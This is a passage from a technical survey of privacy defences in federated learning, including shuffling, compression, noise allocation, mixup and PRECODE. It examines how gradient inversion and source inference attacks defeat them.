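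Language models may have a similar problem. When a batch contains few tokens, the gradient has few nonzero singular values, and TIGER works by finding the corresponding directions. SVDefense removes the weakest directions but still sends the strongest. Luo and colleagues tested an image transformer, but the attack they used reached only 11.5 dB even without a defence, so the result is weak evidence.

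They also offer a theorem, which states that an attack with gradient error ε (not the privacy parameter) has an error of at most

ε + √(1 − T) · ‖G‖

once the participant keeps a share T of the energy. This is an upper limit on the attacker's error. A privacy guarantee would need a lower limit, because an upper limit is also true of an attacker who makes no error at all.

### What a guarantee would require

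Top-k sparsification, sign compression and SVDefense are deterministic, so they carry no formal guarantee. *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* (2024) notes that an attacker can in theory reconstruct the input accurately from a pruned gradient whenever the gradient keeps more entries than the input has dimensions, so it adds a little noise to the remaining entries.

For two-layer networks, *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (2024) proves a lower bound on the reconstruction error when a participant both prunes an update and adds noise to it. The bound is proportional to σ / √(1 − p), where σ is the strength of the noise and p is the share of entries removed. Removing 99 per cent of the entries raises the bound tenfold, but without noise the bound is zero however many entries the participant removes.

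QSGD's random rounding alone does not always hide whether a record was in the training data. Suppose a neuron responds to only one patient's scan. Without the scan, the neuron's gradient is zero, which QSGD always rounds to zero. With the scan, QSGD sometimes sends a nonzero value, and a single nonzero value proves that the scan was in the data.

Randomised compression can be private if it is designed and analysed for that purpose. A participant could send the true sign of one entry with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite sign otherwise. At ε = 1, the sign would be correct 73 per cent of the time. But one record could affect every sign in the update, so the total ε must cover all of them. For a million entries, a total ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001, each sign could be correct only about 50.005 per cent of the time, even with careful accounting of the combined privacy loss. Some schemes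 combine compression with secure shuffling to get more protection from the same amount of randomness.

A simpler way for a silo to save bandwidth is to clip each record's gradient, add noise and then compress the result. Compressing after adding noise leaves ε unchanged. The order matters most for sparsification. If the silo chooses the largest entries from the exact gradient and adds noise only to their values, the list of positions remains unprotected, and positions alone can reveal the words of a text.

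## Shuffling and permuting updates

To invert an update, an attacker must know which number belongs to which parameter. To use the result, it often also needs to know who sent the update. Several defences keep the numbers and scramble one of these links. All of them go by the name of shuffling, but they scramble different things:

- All silos rearrange the entries of their updates in the same secret order.
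- All silos rearrange the units inside the network, which leaves a model that still works.
- Each silo adds noise to its update and rearranges the entries in an order of its own.
- An intermediary, called a shuffler, mixes messages from many participants so that the server cannot tell who sent what.

| Procedure | Who knows the order | What one colluding silo can undo | What the server still sees | Main cost |
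|---|---|---|---|---|
| One secret order for all | Every silo | Everyone's protection | All the values, and how alike the updates are | Managing a shared key |
| Permuting the network's units | Every silo, or a secure chip in each | Everyone's protection in that round | A complete model in a different order | Secure chips |
| Noise plus a private order | Each silo knows its own, but all share a decryption key | Everyone's shuffling, though the noise remains | Noisy values out of order | Hours of computation |
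| Mixing by a shuffler | The shuffler | Only its own share of the mixing | Every message, without the sender's name | An extra party, sometimes more traffic |

### One secret order for all silos

Suppose two silos have the updates (1, 4, 2) and (3, 0, 5), whose average is (2, 2, 3.5). They agree to send the third entry first, then the first, then the second. The server receives (2, 1, 4) and (5, 3, 0) and returns their average, (3.5, 2, 2). Each silo puts the entries back in order and gets (2, 2, 3.5). The server does not need to know the order because it averages each position separately.

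*Separation of Powers in Federated Learning* (Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues, 2021) describes Truda, a system for federations of hospitals or banks. The participants shuffle each update in a secret order, which they derive from a shared key and a number that changes every round. They also split each update among several servers, which run on trusted hardware. The secret order is meant to protect the data if that hardware fails.

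Two versions of the 2019 gradient-matching attack recovered recognisable copies of 66.6 and 83.7 per cent of 1,000 small photographs from unprotected updates, but none when the entries were permuted. Both also failed when the attacker received only 60 per cent of the entries, in their normal order. Models trained with Truda were as accurate as ordinary ones. Ten rounds of training with four silos took 76 seconds with Truda, including the time for hardware protection and splitting, compared with 54 seconds without it.

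These attacks, like those in the early tests of pruning, did not account for the defence. They compared a dummy gradient in the normal order with a real gradient in a scrambled order. The experiment confirms that these attacks need the correct order, but it does not show how hard that order is to find.

The server can also still see the length of each update, which is the same in any order. Because all silos use the same order, the distances between their updates don't change either, so the server can tell which hospitals have similar data.

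The greatest weakness is the shared key, because a single silo can expose everyone by giving it to the server. Cheng and colleagues assume that no silo will do this. They also mention that one of the silos may run the aggregation. That silo already has the key, so the secret order does not protect the others from it.

### What reordering hides in a fully connected layer

In the earlier example of a fully connected layer, the input was (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). One neuron had a bias gradient of −0.4 and weight gradients of (−0.08, −0.32, −0.20). Suppose a second neuron has a bias gradient of 0.2 and weight gradients of (0.04, 0.16, 0.10).

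If the silo swaps the two rows along with their bias gradients, the server divides as before and gets (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) from either row. If the silo swaps the rows but leaves the bias gradients in place, the server gets (−0.1, −0.4, −0.25) and (−0.4, −1.6, −1). Both are negative multiples of the input, so the server still recovers the picture, but as a negative with the wrong brightness.

Reordering the entries within each row hides more. If the silo moves the last entry to the front of both rows, the division gives (0.5, 0.2, 0.8), so the server has all the input values but not their positions. If the input is a photograph, the server gets jumbled pixels but can still work out how much of the picture is dark. If the input is a patient's age, temperature and blood pressure, the values 38.1, 67 and 142 are easy to put back in order unless the silo has rescaled them. If the silo reorders many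 records the same way, the server could also look for pixels that tend to be bright together, since these are usually neighbours.

Truda also moves entries between rows, so the server receives all the numbers in one unordered set. With a single neuron this would hide little, because the server would receive −0.4, −0.32, −0.20 and −0.08, and dividing the others by −0.4 would again reveal the three input values. With a thousand neurons, the server would have to work out which of hundreds of thousands of products belong together. That is much harder, but nobody has proved how hard, and a permutation without noise provides no differential privacy.

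### Permuting the units of the network

The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Suppose neuron A outputs 2, neuron B outputs 5, and the next layer computes 3 · A + 1 · B = 11. If A and B swap places and keep their weights, the sum is 1 · 5 + 3 · 2, which is still 11. In general, a participant can reorder the rows of one layer's weights, together with the biases, without changing the function the network computes, as long as it reorders the columns of the next layer's weights in the same way.

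This symmetry protects very little by itself, since gradient matching works as well on the reordered network as on the original. A participant also has to permute the input side of the first layer. The model then works on pictures with their pixels scrambled in the same order, and a successful inversion produces a scrambled picture.

In *Neural Network Shuffling for Secure and Private Federated Learning*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024) do both with Tazza, a system they designed for phones and similar devices. In each round, the secure chips in the participating devices agree on a random seed, and each chip derives the order from it. After training, the chip permutes the weights and adds a little noise. The device then sends the server the permuted model and at least one training record with its values in the same scrambled order. The server runs every model on these records and separates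 participants whose models behave suspiciously.

The table gives the average PSNR of reconstructions by the 2020 attack.

| Data | No defence | Smallest 90% of entries removed | Clipping and moderate noise | Tazza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 47.1 dB | 4.9 dB | 6.9 dB | 5.0 dB |
| Small photographs | 18.1 dB | 13.2 dB | 15.6 dB | 11.7 dB |
| Larger photographs | 12.2 dB | 10.2 dB | 12.1 dB | 9.9 dB |
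| Heart recordings | 23.6 dB | −7.4 dB | 19.3 dB | 17.0 dB |

PSNR is a poor measure for this defence, which should be judged by whether the server can find the original order. Lee and colleagues found that an image of a digit with its pixels scrambled usually scores only 6 to 8 dB against the original, so an attacker could recover every pixel value and still appear to have failed.

Tazza's seed has only 32 bits, so it can produce at most about 4.3 billion of the more than 10¹⁹³⁰ possible orders of a digit image's 784 pixels. Lee and colleagues give the larger number as a reason why trying every order is impractical, but the server has a scrambled record from each participant and could try every seed until the pictures made sense. A longer seed would fix this with almost no overhead.

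The server can also compare the permuted weights with the model it sent out. Lee and colleagues tried this for the first layer of a digit classifier after one training step, and the guessed positions were wrong by about 280 places on average, while random guesses would be wrong by about 261. This is surprising because each pixel has a list of weights, one for every neuron, and a single step barely changes them, so the old and new lists should be easy to pair up unless the noise is strong. Lee and colleagues describe the noise as small, so a better search would probably succeed.

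A dishonest participant can learn the order even more simply, because it controls the weights that go into its secure chip and sees the ones that come out. If it gives each pixel a different large weight, it can read the order from the output despite a little noise. Everyone uses the same order in that round, so the server could then unscramble every other participant's model.

Tazza's advantage is speed. On a small Nvidia computer, local training took 1.0 second with Tazza, 0.9 with no defence and 2.5 with clipping and noise. Tazza suits networks built from fully connected layers better than convolutional ones, whose filters depend on which pixels are neighbours. Lee and colleagues suggest rewriting convolutions as matrix multiplications, but a 3 × 3 filter for colour pictures has only 27 inputs, so reordering them would hide much less than in a fully connected layer.

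### Why mixing strengthens noise

A shuffler hides who sent a message but does not change its content. Shuffling combined with noise can improve the privacy guarantee, an effect known as privacy amplification.

Suppose that each participant reports a yes or a no, and gives the wrong answer with a probability of one in four. A server that sees the names learns something about each person, since a yes is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes. This corresponds to ε = 1.1. After mixing, the server sees only how many participants said yes. If one person's true answer changes from no to yes, the expected count rises by 0.5. The other participants' random errors make the count vary much more than that in a large group:

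| Participants | Change caused by one person | Standard deviation caused by the others' errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 43 |

Shuffling strengthens the protection that existing noise gives, but it cannot create privacy by itself. Participants' answers already contain errors before they are mixed. The shuffler only prevents the server from telling one person's errors from another's, so everyone's errors protect everyone else. If all participants answered truthfully, the last column would be zero, and a server that knew all the other answers could work out the remaining one.

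A theorem from 2019 by Balle and colleagues puts numbers on the effect. If n participants each send one message with a local guarantee of ε₀, the mixed messages have a guarantee of order

min(1, ε₀) · e^(ε₀) · √(ln(1/δ) / n)

provided that ε₀ is at most ½ · ln(n / ln(1/δ)). For δ = 0.00001, that limit is negative when n is below 12, so the theorem promises nothing to a federation of five hospitals. With 100 participants, it applies up to about ε₀ = 1.1.

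Silos can get round this by sending a separate randomised message for each record, which gives the shuffler thousands of messages to mix. Lowy and Razaviyayn proved that silos with a trusted shuffler can match the accuracy of central privacy. But a colluding silo can tell the server which messages are its own. This doesn't reveal anyone else's messages, but it leaves fewer messages for them to be confused with, which can seriously weaken privacy if the colluding silo holds most of the records. If the shuffler itself colludes, only the local noise still protects the records.

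### FedPerm

In *FedPerm*, Mozaffari, Marathe and Dice (2022) try to get the same benefit without a shuffler. Each participant clips its update, adds noise and shuffles the parameters into a secret order. Ignoring the noise, a participant with the update (1, 4, 2) might send (2, 1, 4). The server then has to average updates whose parameters are in different orders.

The participant also sends encrypted instructions for restoring the order. The first entry of the original update is now in second place, so the first instruction is (0, 1, 0). The server multiplies the encrypted zeros and ones by the numbers it received and adds the products, which gives an encryption of 0 · 2 + 1 · 1 + 0 · 4 = 1. It adds up the results from all participants without being able to read them, and the participants decrypt the total.

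A model with d parameters needs d instructions of length d, or d² encryptions. Even the small digit classifier in the experiments, with 7,850 parameters, would need about 62 million per participant per round. Mozaffari and colleagues therefore divide the parameters into blocks and reuse the same few orders for every block. They trained two versions for 50 rounds with 15 participants and reported a total ε of 4.

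| Version | Encryptions per participant | Participant's encryption time | Server's time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 160,000 | 52 seconds | 21 minutes | 32.9% |
| Heavy | 6.4 million | 32 minutes | 16.4 hours | 72.4% |

Without privacy protection, the model reached 91.0 per cent. At the same nominal ε, it reached 53.5 per cent when a trusted server added the noise and 13.7 per cent when the participants added it without shuffling. At 16.4 hours per round, the heavy version would run on the server for 34 days.

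FedPerm beat a trusted server, although a trusted server normally needs less noise. The privacy calculation probably explains this. Mozaffari and colleagues use Balle and colleagues' theorem but replace the number of participants, n, with the number of parameters or blocks being shuffled. The theorem assumes that changing one participant's data changes only one of the n messages, but in FedPerm it can change all of that participant's parameters. If every parameter becomes slightly larger, so does their total, and shuffling can't hide this because the total is the same in any order. The participants therefore probably added less noise than ε = 4 requires, and the accuracy figures are not a fair comparison.

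In FedPerm's basic design, all participants also share one decryption key. If any participant gives that key to the server, everyone's secret shuffling order is revealed. Only the noise would then protect the other participants, and FedPerm deliberately keeps that noise weak because it relies on the shuffling.

### Regrouping anonymous updates

A shuffler that mixes whole updates leaves each one intact, so the server can still run gradient inversion on an anonymous update. A reconstructed letter may contain the patient's name and the hospital's address. The sender may also be easy to recognise from one round to the next.

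Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko, in *Fingerprint Attack*, regroup shuffled, anonymous updates by participant. A participant who always writes about the same subject produces similar inputs to a fully connected layer from round to round, and therefore similar gradients. The server compares the directions of the updates from one round with those from the next and pairs them to maximise total similarity. Repeating this over successive rounds gives a chain of updates for each participant.

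With 20 participants, each holding news posts on one topic, the attack grouped all the updates from ten rounds correctly. With 70 participants, each holding one speaker's side of many conversations, about 50 per cent of the updates in a typical group came from the same person, compared with 15 per cent for random groups. The perfect score on the news posts depended on the model barely changing between rounds, and it fell to 53 per cent when the server updated the model in steps 100 times as large. Xu and colleagues point out that the risk may therefore grow towards the end of training, when steps are usually small.

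Enough noise stopped the attack. For the news posts, clipping and noise at ε = 2.2 reduced its success rate to about 22 per cent, close to the 21 per cent expected by chance. But for 20 of the speakers, clipping without noise raised the success rate from 50 to as much as 100 per cent, and it was still 91 per cent with noise at ε = 3.1. Clipping probably stops a few unusual sentences from dominating an update, so the speaker's normal style shows more clearly. Noise also slowed training. The model needed about three times as many steps at moderate noise levels, and each pass through the data took about four times as long.

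In a small federation, the server needs only one clue to identify the client behind a whole chain of updates. If one of five hospitals is a children's hospital, the server may recognise its updates immediately.

### Tracing a record to its owner

In a source inference attack, the server tries to identify which participant trained on a particular record. It runs every participant's model on the record and picks the participant whose model performs best. Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi (2026), in *Protection Against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, give the example of a hospital that specialises in cancer. If the server learns that a patient's record came from there, it can guess the diagnosis. Noise that protects single records does little to prevent the attack, because the attack exploits differences between whole hospitals.

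Shuffling should prevent this by removing the names from the models. Athanasiou and colleagues show that a server can restore them if it has a few records similar to the target's. A drug company that runs the server might know some of a hospital's other patients, for example. They tested three kinds of shuffling:

- **Whole models:** The server tries every model on the similar records and assigns the most accurate one to the target.
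- **Layers:** The shuffler mixes each layer separately. The server tests only the last layers, which differ most between participants, and uses averages for the rest.
- **Single parameters:** The shuffler mixes the participants' values for each parameter separately. The server starts from the average model, tries each participant's value for one parameter of the last layer at a time, and keeps the one that works best on the similar records.

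Each test federation had ten participants, so random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The participants' data differed greatly. On a 100-category photograph dataset, source inference succeeded about 78 per cent of the time when the shuffler mixed whole models and about 60 per cent when it mixed layers. On a simpler dataset, mixing single parameters reduced success from 50 to 28 per cent. The server had similar records amounting to 5 per cent of the size of the target's dataset, and the figures are for the training round most favourable to the attack.

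Athanasiou and colleagues' own defence mixes single bits. Take the third entries of the two updates at the start of this section, 2 and 5. Each silo divides its number by 3 and by 5 and keeps the remainders, which are 2 and 2 for the first silo and 2 and 0 for the second. It writes a remainder as that many ones, followed by zeros:

| | Remainder after dividing by 3 | Remainder after dividing by 5 |
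|---|---|---|
| Silo with 2 | 110 | 11000 |
| Silo with 5 | 110 | 00000 |
| Ones after mixing | 4 | 2 |

The shuffler mixes all the bits in each column. The server counts four ones in the first column, so the sum of the two numbers leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. It counts two ones in the second column, so the sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The only number below 15 that fits both remainders is 7, the correct sum. Real parameters are decimals, so the silos first multiply them by a power of ten and round down.

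This is, in effect, secure aggregation using a shuffler. It reduced source inference to random guessing in every test. With ten participants and five decimal places, each silo sent 1.81 times as much data as usual, and accuracy on the harder photographs fell from about 55 to 53 per cent. The silos can run the shuffler themselves as a chain of servers, one per silo, with layers of encryption around the messages. One honest server is enough to keep the mixing secret, so each silo has to trust only its own server.

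The example shows that the server can learn more than the sum, so the claim by Athanasiou and colleagues that it learns nothing else is not quite true. The count of four ones is possible only if both remainders were 2, and 2 and 5 are the only whole numbers with those remainders that add up to 7. The server has recovered both values, though not who sent which. With ten silos, many more combinations fit the same counts, so the extra leak per parameter is much smaller. Nobody seems to have tested an attack that uses this leak. The known limits of secure aggregation also apply, so the sum does not protect a silo whose partners all collude with the server.

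### Silos with different privacy levels

Anonymity is harder to preserve when silos choose their own ε. The server should give noisier updates less weight, so it has to know each update's ε. In the earlier example with a psychiatric clinic at ε = 0.1 and eight hospitals at ε = 1, the ε attached to the clinic's update identifies the clinic, however well the shuffler mixes the updates.

*IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) first shows how a server can exploit these labels. The server trains a neural network to remove noise from gradients, using the declared ε to estimate how much noise to expect. It then uses a second network, trained on data from a similar source, to infer what kind of data the participant has. In the main experiments, the participants were households with electricity meters, and the server tried to infer, for example, whether people used power mostly by day or by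 night.

The IntraShuffler defence groups participants with the same ε and merges groups that are too small with their neighbours. Within each group, it shuffles the values of each parameter separately. All members of a group have the same weight in the average, so shuffling does not change it. The table shows how often the server guessed correctly.

| ε per round | Noise only | Noise and whole updates shuffled | IntraShuffler |
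|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 41% | 38% | 32% |
| Above 1, up to 4 | 63% | 55% | 34% |
| Above 4 | 81% | 72% | 36% |

IntraShuffler helped most where the noise was weakest. The model's prediction error was almost the same as with ordinary shuffling (0.424 and 0.423 in one test). In another test, mixing all participants together regardless of ε raised the error from 0.393 to 0.518, because the server could no longer favour the less noisy updates.

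Riya and colleagues argue that undoing the mixing is hopeless because, with four participants and 10,000 parameters, there are about 10⁶⁰²¹ ways to put one update back together. But Athanasiou and colleagues' attack chooses one parameter at a time, which would take only 40,000 trials. A better argument for mixing is that this attack needs records similar to the target's, which the server in Riya and colleagues' tests does not have. A server that coordinates hospitals may well have some. It would still have to cope with the noise, and nobody has tried this combination.

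The experiments had 200 participants, of whom 20 took part in each round. Mixing does not protect a participant who is alone in its group, so the psychiatric clinic would have to join the hospitals' group and accept the same weight as they do.

### Shuffling the order of the hospitals

Hospitals can also train one after another, each passing the model to the next, so there are no separate updates to average. *TriCon-SF* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines this arrangement with three kinds of shuffling. Each hospital divides its data into segments and picks one at random for training. The server draws a new order of hospitals for every round. Yan and colleagues call the third kind layer shuffling, but their algorithm adds noise to a few randomly chosen layers before training starts.

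If the hospitals immediately before and after the target collude, they can subtract the model the first passed on from the model the second received and get the target's update. In a federation of five with a new random order each round, two given hospitals will be on either side of a given third in one round out of ten, on average. Over ten rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is about 65 per cent. A random order therefore makes it hard for colluders to choose when to attack a hospital, but over enough rounds any pair will probably get the chance.

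In a test with tumour genomes spread unevenly over 20 participants, TriCon-SF classified 80.9 per cent correctly, compared with 68.5 per cent for FedAvg. Training in sequence probably explains most of this gain in accuracy. The evidence that TriCon-SF protects privacy is much weaker. Yan and colleagues show reconstructed faces that are recognisable without protection and look like random noise with it. But the protected version combined shuffling with clipping and strong noise, and the clipping and noise alone could have produced the same result.

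## Changing only the most revealing parts, or the local training itself

Uniform noise lowers accuracy partly because it disturbs every entry of an update equally, including entries that reveal almost nothing about a record. A participant could instead disturb only the entries an attacker needs most, or train in a way that makes its gradients less revealing. The table describes four defences of these kinds.

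| Defence | What the participant computes | What it changes | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal allocation | How strongly each gradient entry reacts to the record, relative to its size | The strength of the noise, or the choice of entries to remove | The altered gradient |
| Soteria | Which parts of one layer's input reveal most about the image | That layer's gradient | The altered layer, with exact gradients for all the others |
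| OUTPOST | How risky each layer is at each local step | The gradients of some local steps | The resulting change in the model |
| Shadow defence | Which areas of an image an attacker could reconstruct | The training images | An update computed on the noisy images |

### Where noise does the least harm

Chen, Gürsoy and Lei derive the best allocation in *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks*. Two properties of each gradient entry matter. One is its sensitivity sᵢ, which measures how fast the entry changes when the record changes. The other is its size |gᵢ|, because noise in a large entry disturbs the training step more. If entry i receives noise with variance vᵢ, then

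information for the attacker = Σ sᵢ² / vᵢ

damage to the training step = Σ gᵢ² · vᵢ

For a given amount of damage, the attacker learns least when

vᵢ = λ · sᵢ / |gᵢ|

where λ sets the overall strength. Small entries that react strongly to the record therefore get the most noise. Take two equally sensitive entries of sizes 1 and 0.1. The rule gives the second ten times the variance of the first, and for the same damage the attacker gets 40 per cent less information than with equal noise. For pruning, the same reasoning says to remove the entries with the highest ratio of sensitivity to size. (The printed theorem says the lowest, which contradicts the paper's own objective and is probably a slip.)

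Computing all the sensitivities exactly for one small colour photograph would take about 3,000 times as much memory as the model, so Chen and colleagues estimate them from a few random directions. In tests against the 2020 attack on handwritten digits, removing 80 per cent of the entries by their rule protected about as well as removing the smallest 90 per cent, and the model learned faster. On small photographs, removing 70 per cent by their rule gave a better trade-off than ordinary pruning at 90 per cent.

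The 2020 attack treats all entries alike, whereas an attacker who knew the rule would put more trust in the entries with less noise. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, describe the best possible attacker of this kind. When the required match is close to exact, it looks for the record x that maximises

log p(g | x) + log p(x)

where p(g | x) is the probability that the defence turns x into the received gradient g, and p(x) is how plausible x is as a record. They tried an approximation on a defence that sets a random half of the entries to zero and adds noise. Compared with noise alone, setting entries to zero lowered the quality of reconstructed photographs by 5.2 dB for ordinary gradient matching, but by only 1.1 dB for the attack that knew the defence. Some of the advantage of optimal allocation could disappear in the same way.

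Chen and colleagues also apply their rule to DP-SGD. They clip each gradient entry separately and add no noise to the clipped entries, since a small change in the record would not alter them. But removing the record altogether could alter them, so this version gives up the guarantee of differential privacy.

### Soteria

Soteria, which Sun and colleagues published in 2021, protects a single fully connected layer, whose gradients would otherwise reveal the network's internal description of the image. The participant calculates how strongly each number in that description depends on the pixels, chooses the numbers whose removal would most distort a reconstruction, and sets the matching entries of the layer's gradient to zero. All other layers keep their exact gradients.

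The gradients that Soteria leaves unchanged are enough for an attack. Balunović and colleagues reran the 2020 method but left the protected layer out of the comparison. They attacked single photographs on a network whose protected layer held about 80 per cent of the weights, with Soteria removing 80 per cent of that layer's entries. Early in training, the reconstructions were very close to the originals. A higher removal rate would not have helped, because the attack ignores the whole layer. An attacker who does not know which layer is protected can try leaving out each in turn.

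Soteria is also slow. In a comparison in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026), it increased the time for one pass through the data from 84 seconds to over two and a half hours, and lowered accuracy on small photographs from 91.2 to 89.2 per cent.

### Does the risk fall or rise during training?

OUTPOST is based on the view that gradient leakage is a limited threat in practice. In *More Than Enough Is Too Much* (2024), Wang, Hugh and Li point out that the code for the 2019 attack and several successors starts the network with random weights spread over an unusually wide range. When they used the default starting weights of PyTorch, a common software library, the recovered images were much noisier. With a pretrained model, the images were hardly recognisable. On deeper networks, the 2020 attack depended on a setting meant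 for finished models, which participants would not use while training.

OUTPOST therefore protects lightly and mostly at the start. At each local step, the participant does the following:

1. It decides at random whether to alter the gradient at all, with a probability that shrinks from step to step.
2. It measures how widely the weights in each layer are spread, and treats a wide spread as a high risk.
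3. It estimates how informative each gradient entry is. It sets the least informative entries to zero and adds noise to the most informative ones, with more noise in riskier layers.

Wang and colleagues report that OUTPOST balanced accuracy, speed and protection better than four other defences against two attacks. Ren and Zhang, however, found that it reduced accuracy on small photographs to 61.7 per cent. Their participants took only one local step per round, so OUTPOST probably never left the stage where it adds noise most often. A hospital that takes hundreds of local steps should lose less accuracy. But the case for light protection has weakened since 2024, because the attack in *NL-SME* still worked after 250 local steps, although under conditions that favoured it.

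*Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (Jiang, Ma and Yang, 2025) strengthens its protection as training goes on. Gradients shrink during training, but the running averages that many image networks store become more accurate, which helps an attacker who receives them. Both schedules suit the attacks they were designed to counter. A hospital could remove much of the risk from the running averages by not sharing them.

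The shadow defence imitates an attacker. Before federated training, the participant trains an image generator on public images similar to its own. During federated training, the participant computes a trial update and adjusts the generator to reconstruct the participant's images from that update. It then adds the most noise to the areas the generator reproduces best, except where the diagnostic model relies on them. Finally, it trains on the noisy images and sends the resulting update.

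This lowered the PSNR of reconstructed chest X-rays by 3.73 dB and of reconstructed retinal photographs by 2.78 dB. The classification score was less than 1 per cent below that of other leading defences. The 3.73 dB drop means the average squared error was about 2.4 times as large, which is a modest gain in privacy if the original reconstruction was good. Exempting diagnostically important areas is also awkward, since in an X-ray those may be the areas a patient most wants to keep private.

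### Mixing records in a batch

The other defences in this section change the training itself. One approach is to arrange batches so that their gradients mix well. In the earlier batch of two records, (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.1), dividing one neuron's gradients gave (0.28, 0.72, 0.42), which is four-fifths of the first record and one-fifth of the second. Suppose another neuron weights the two equally and gives (0.4, 0.6, 0.3). A server that knows both sets of weights can undo the mixing:

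[(0.28, 0.72, 0.42) − 0.4 · (0.4, 0.6, 0.3)] / 0.6 = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5)

If every neuron weighted the records equally, every division would give (0.4, 0.6, 0.3), and the server could recover only the records' average from this layer. A participant can get closer to equal weighting by putting similar records in the same batch, such as scans with the same diagnosis, though the model may then learn more slowly because each step pulls it towards one diagnosis.

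The weights will never be exactly equal, and without noise, even a tiny difference lets the server separate the records. If one neuron weights them 0.51 to 0.49 and the other 0.5 to 0.5, the server has to divide by 0.02 instead of 0.6. The problem is then ill-conditioned: an error of 0.01 in the first mixture becomes an error of 0.5 in the recovered record. Mixing therefore greatly amplifies the effect of a little noise, but it protects poorly on its own.

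### Training on blended records

A participant can also blend the records before computing the gradient. Mixup, originally a method for improving accuracy, replaces two images and their labels with weighted averages:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Even a perfect gradient inversion then recovers only the blend. But *InstaHide* (2020) points out that a participant who blends k images at a time and goes through its data T times uses each image in kT blends. With four images per blend and 50 passes, each image appears in 200 blends. The server can combine these as in the calculation above, and the blended labels may even reveal the weights, since a label that is 80 per cent pneumonia and 20 per cent healthy shows how much each image contributed.

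*InstaHide* proposes a stronger version, in which the participant blends its private image with several others, some of which may be public, and then flips the sign of each pixel at random. Pixel values are centred on zero, so a blend of (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) could become (−0.3, −0.1, −0.2). The network trains on the resulting images.

Carlini and colleagues broke this scheme within months. According to *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* (2021), they used only the absolute pixel values, which the sign flips do not change. They first trained a network on public images to recognise when two scrambled pictures contained the same private image. They then solved for the private images that best fit the absolute values. The 2021 paper itself attacks a version that alters each private image before blending it, so that no two blends contain exactly the same image.

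These attacks start from the scrambled pictures. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) notes that a federated server does not receive those pictures. It would first have to recover them from gradients, and the usual assumption that neighbouring pixels look alike would not help, because scrambled pictures look like static. InstaHide may therefore protect better in a federation than Carlini and colleagues' result suggests. But where a single division recovers the input exactly, the server gets the scrambled pictures and can run these attacks on them.

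Pleșa, Clérot and colleagues, in *Augmented Mixup Procedure for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Training*, try to make unmixing harder by adding controlled disturbances to the records before blending them, which makes the resulting equations ill-conditioned. On four image collections, their models were about as accurate as InstaHide's or better under strong privacy settings, and reconstructions were much worse in tests that included a large-scale attack on the equations. However, their participants train one model centrally on blended data instead of exchanging gradients, so the tests do not show how well the method would protect a participant's updates.

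Milder changes to the images have protected them poorly early in training. ATS, a defence from 2021, searches for sequences of three to six alterations that make gradients harder to invert without making the model much less accurate. Balunović and colleagues could still reconstruct large parts of the altered images during the first training steps, although the defence worked better later.

### Random learning rates

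A participant can also vary its learning rate at random and keep the values secret. This achieves little with a single local step, because the rate cancels in the division, as the clipping factor does. The 2020 attack does not need the rate because it compares only gradient directions.

Using a different random learning rate for each parameter would make the division that recovers the input less accurate. If the rates varied by up to 10 per cent either way, each recovered value could be wrong by up to about 22 per cent. But the server could reduce this error by averaging the results from many neurons. Zero entries in the update would also stay zero, so in a simple word-list model the update would still reveal which words the user typed.

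Secret learning rates should help more when a participant takes many local steps, because the attack in *NL-SME* assumes that the server knows the training settings. The protection would still be limited, because 25 steps with one random rate each add only 25 unknowns, and the server can estimate them from the thousands or millions of numbers it receives.

### PRECODE

PRECODE adds a random layer to the model, usually just before the final classification. An encoder turns the network's description of the image into 256 averages and 256 standard deviations, which define 256 normal distributions. The participant draws one random number from each, and a decoder turns these numbers back into a description the classifier can use. The participant sends the gradients of the whole extended model.

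The random layer disrupts gradient matching because the attack draws new random numbers each time it tries an image. Even the correct image gives a different gradient each time, so the search has no steady direction. Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022), in *Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage*, found that this reduced the quality of reconstructed small photographs from 59.5 to 5.5 dB on a fully connected network, while accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

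The protection disappeared when the attackers ignored the gradients of the random layer and everything after it. The attack then needed about three times as many iterations but reached 49.5 dB. Balunović and colleagues recovered the images perfectly without any search by applying the division to the first layer.

Scheliga and colleagues suggest removing the biases to prevent the division. For a single record, this would hide little more than the brightness, because each row of the weight gradient is still a multiple of the input.

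Their main remedy is to add noise to the layers before PRECODE. The table shows the PSNR of photographs reconstructed by the attack that ignores the random layers. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Network | No defence | PRECODE | Noise in all layers | PRECODE and noise in earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 59.5 dB | 49.5 dB | 18.7 dB | 11.4 dB |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 16.3 dB | 10.2 dB | 16.0 dB | 10.0 dB |
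| Vision transformer | 31.0 dB | 10.8 dB | 11.4 dB | 8.0 dB |

Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in every case. PRECODE still seems useful on the last two networks, where an attacker who ignores the later layers loses more information. But the attacker may not have to ignore them, because the decoder is a fully connected layer whose input is the list of random numbers. For a single record, the server could recover that list by division, then hold it fixed while searching for the image. The results in the table do not cover such an attack.

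### NODE

Ren and Zhang published one of two new defence frameworks in November 2026. They describe earlier defences as different ways of steering the same training process, which lets them compare how each affects convergence. They then propose NODE, which adds noise at right angles to the gradient. The participant draws random noise, removes any part that points along the gradient g, and scales the rest in proportion to the gradient's length:

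g′ = g + ‖g‖ · tan θ · n

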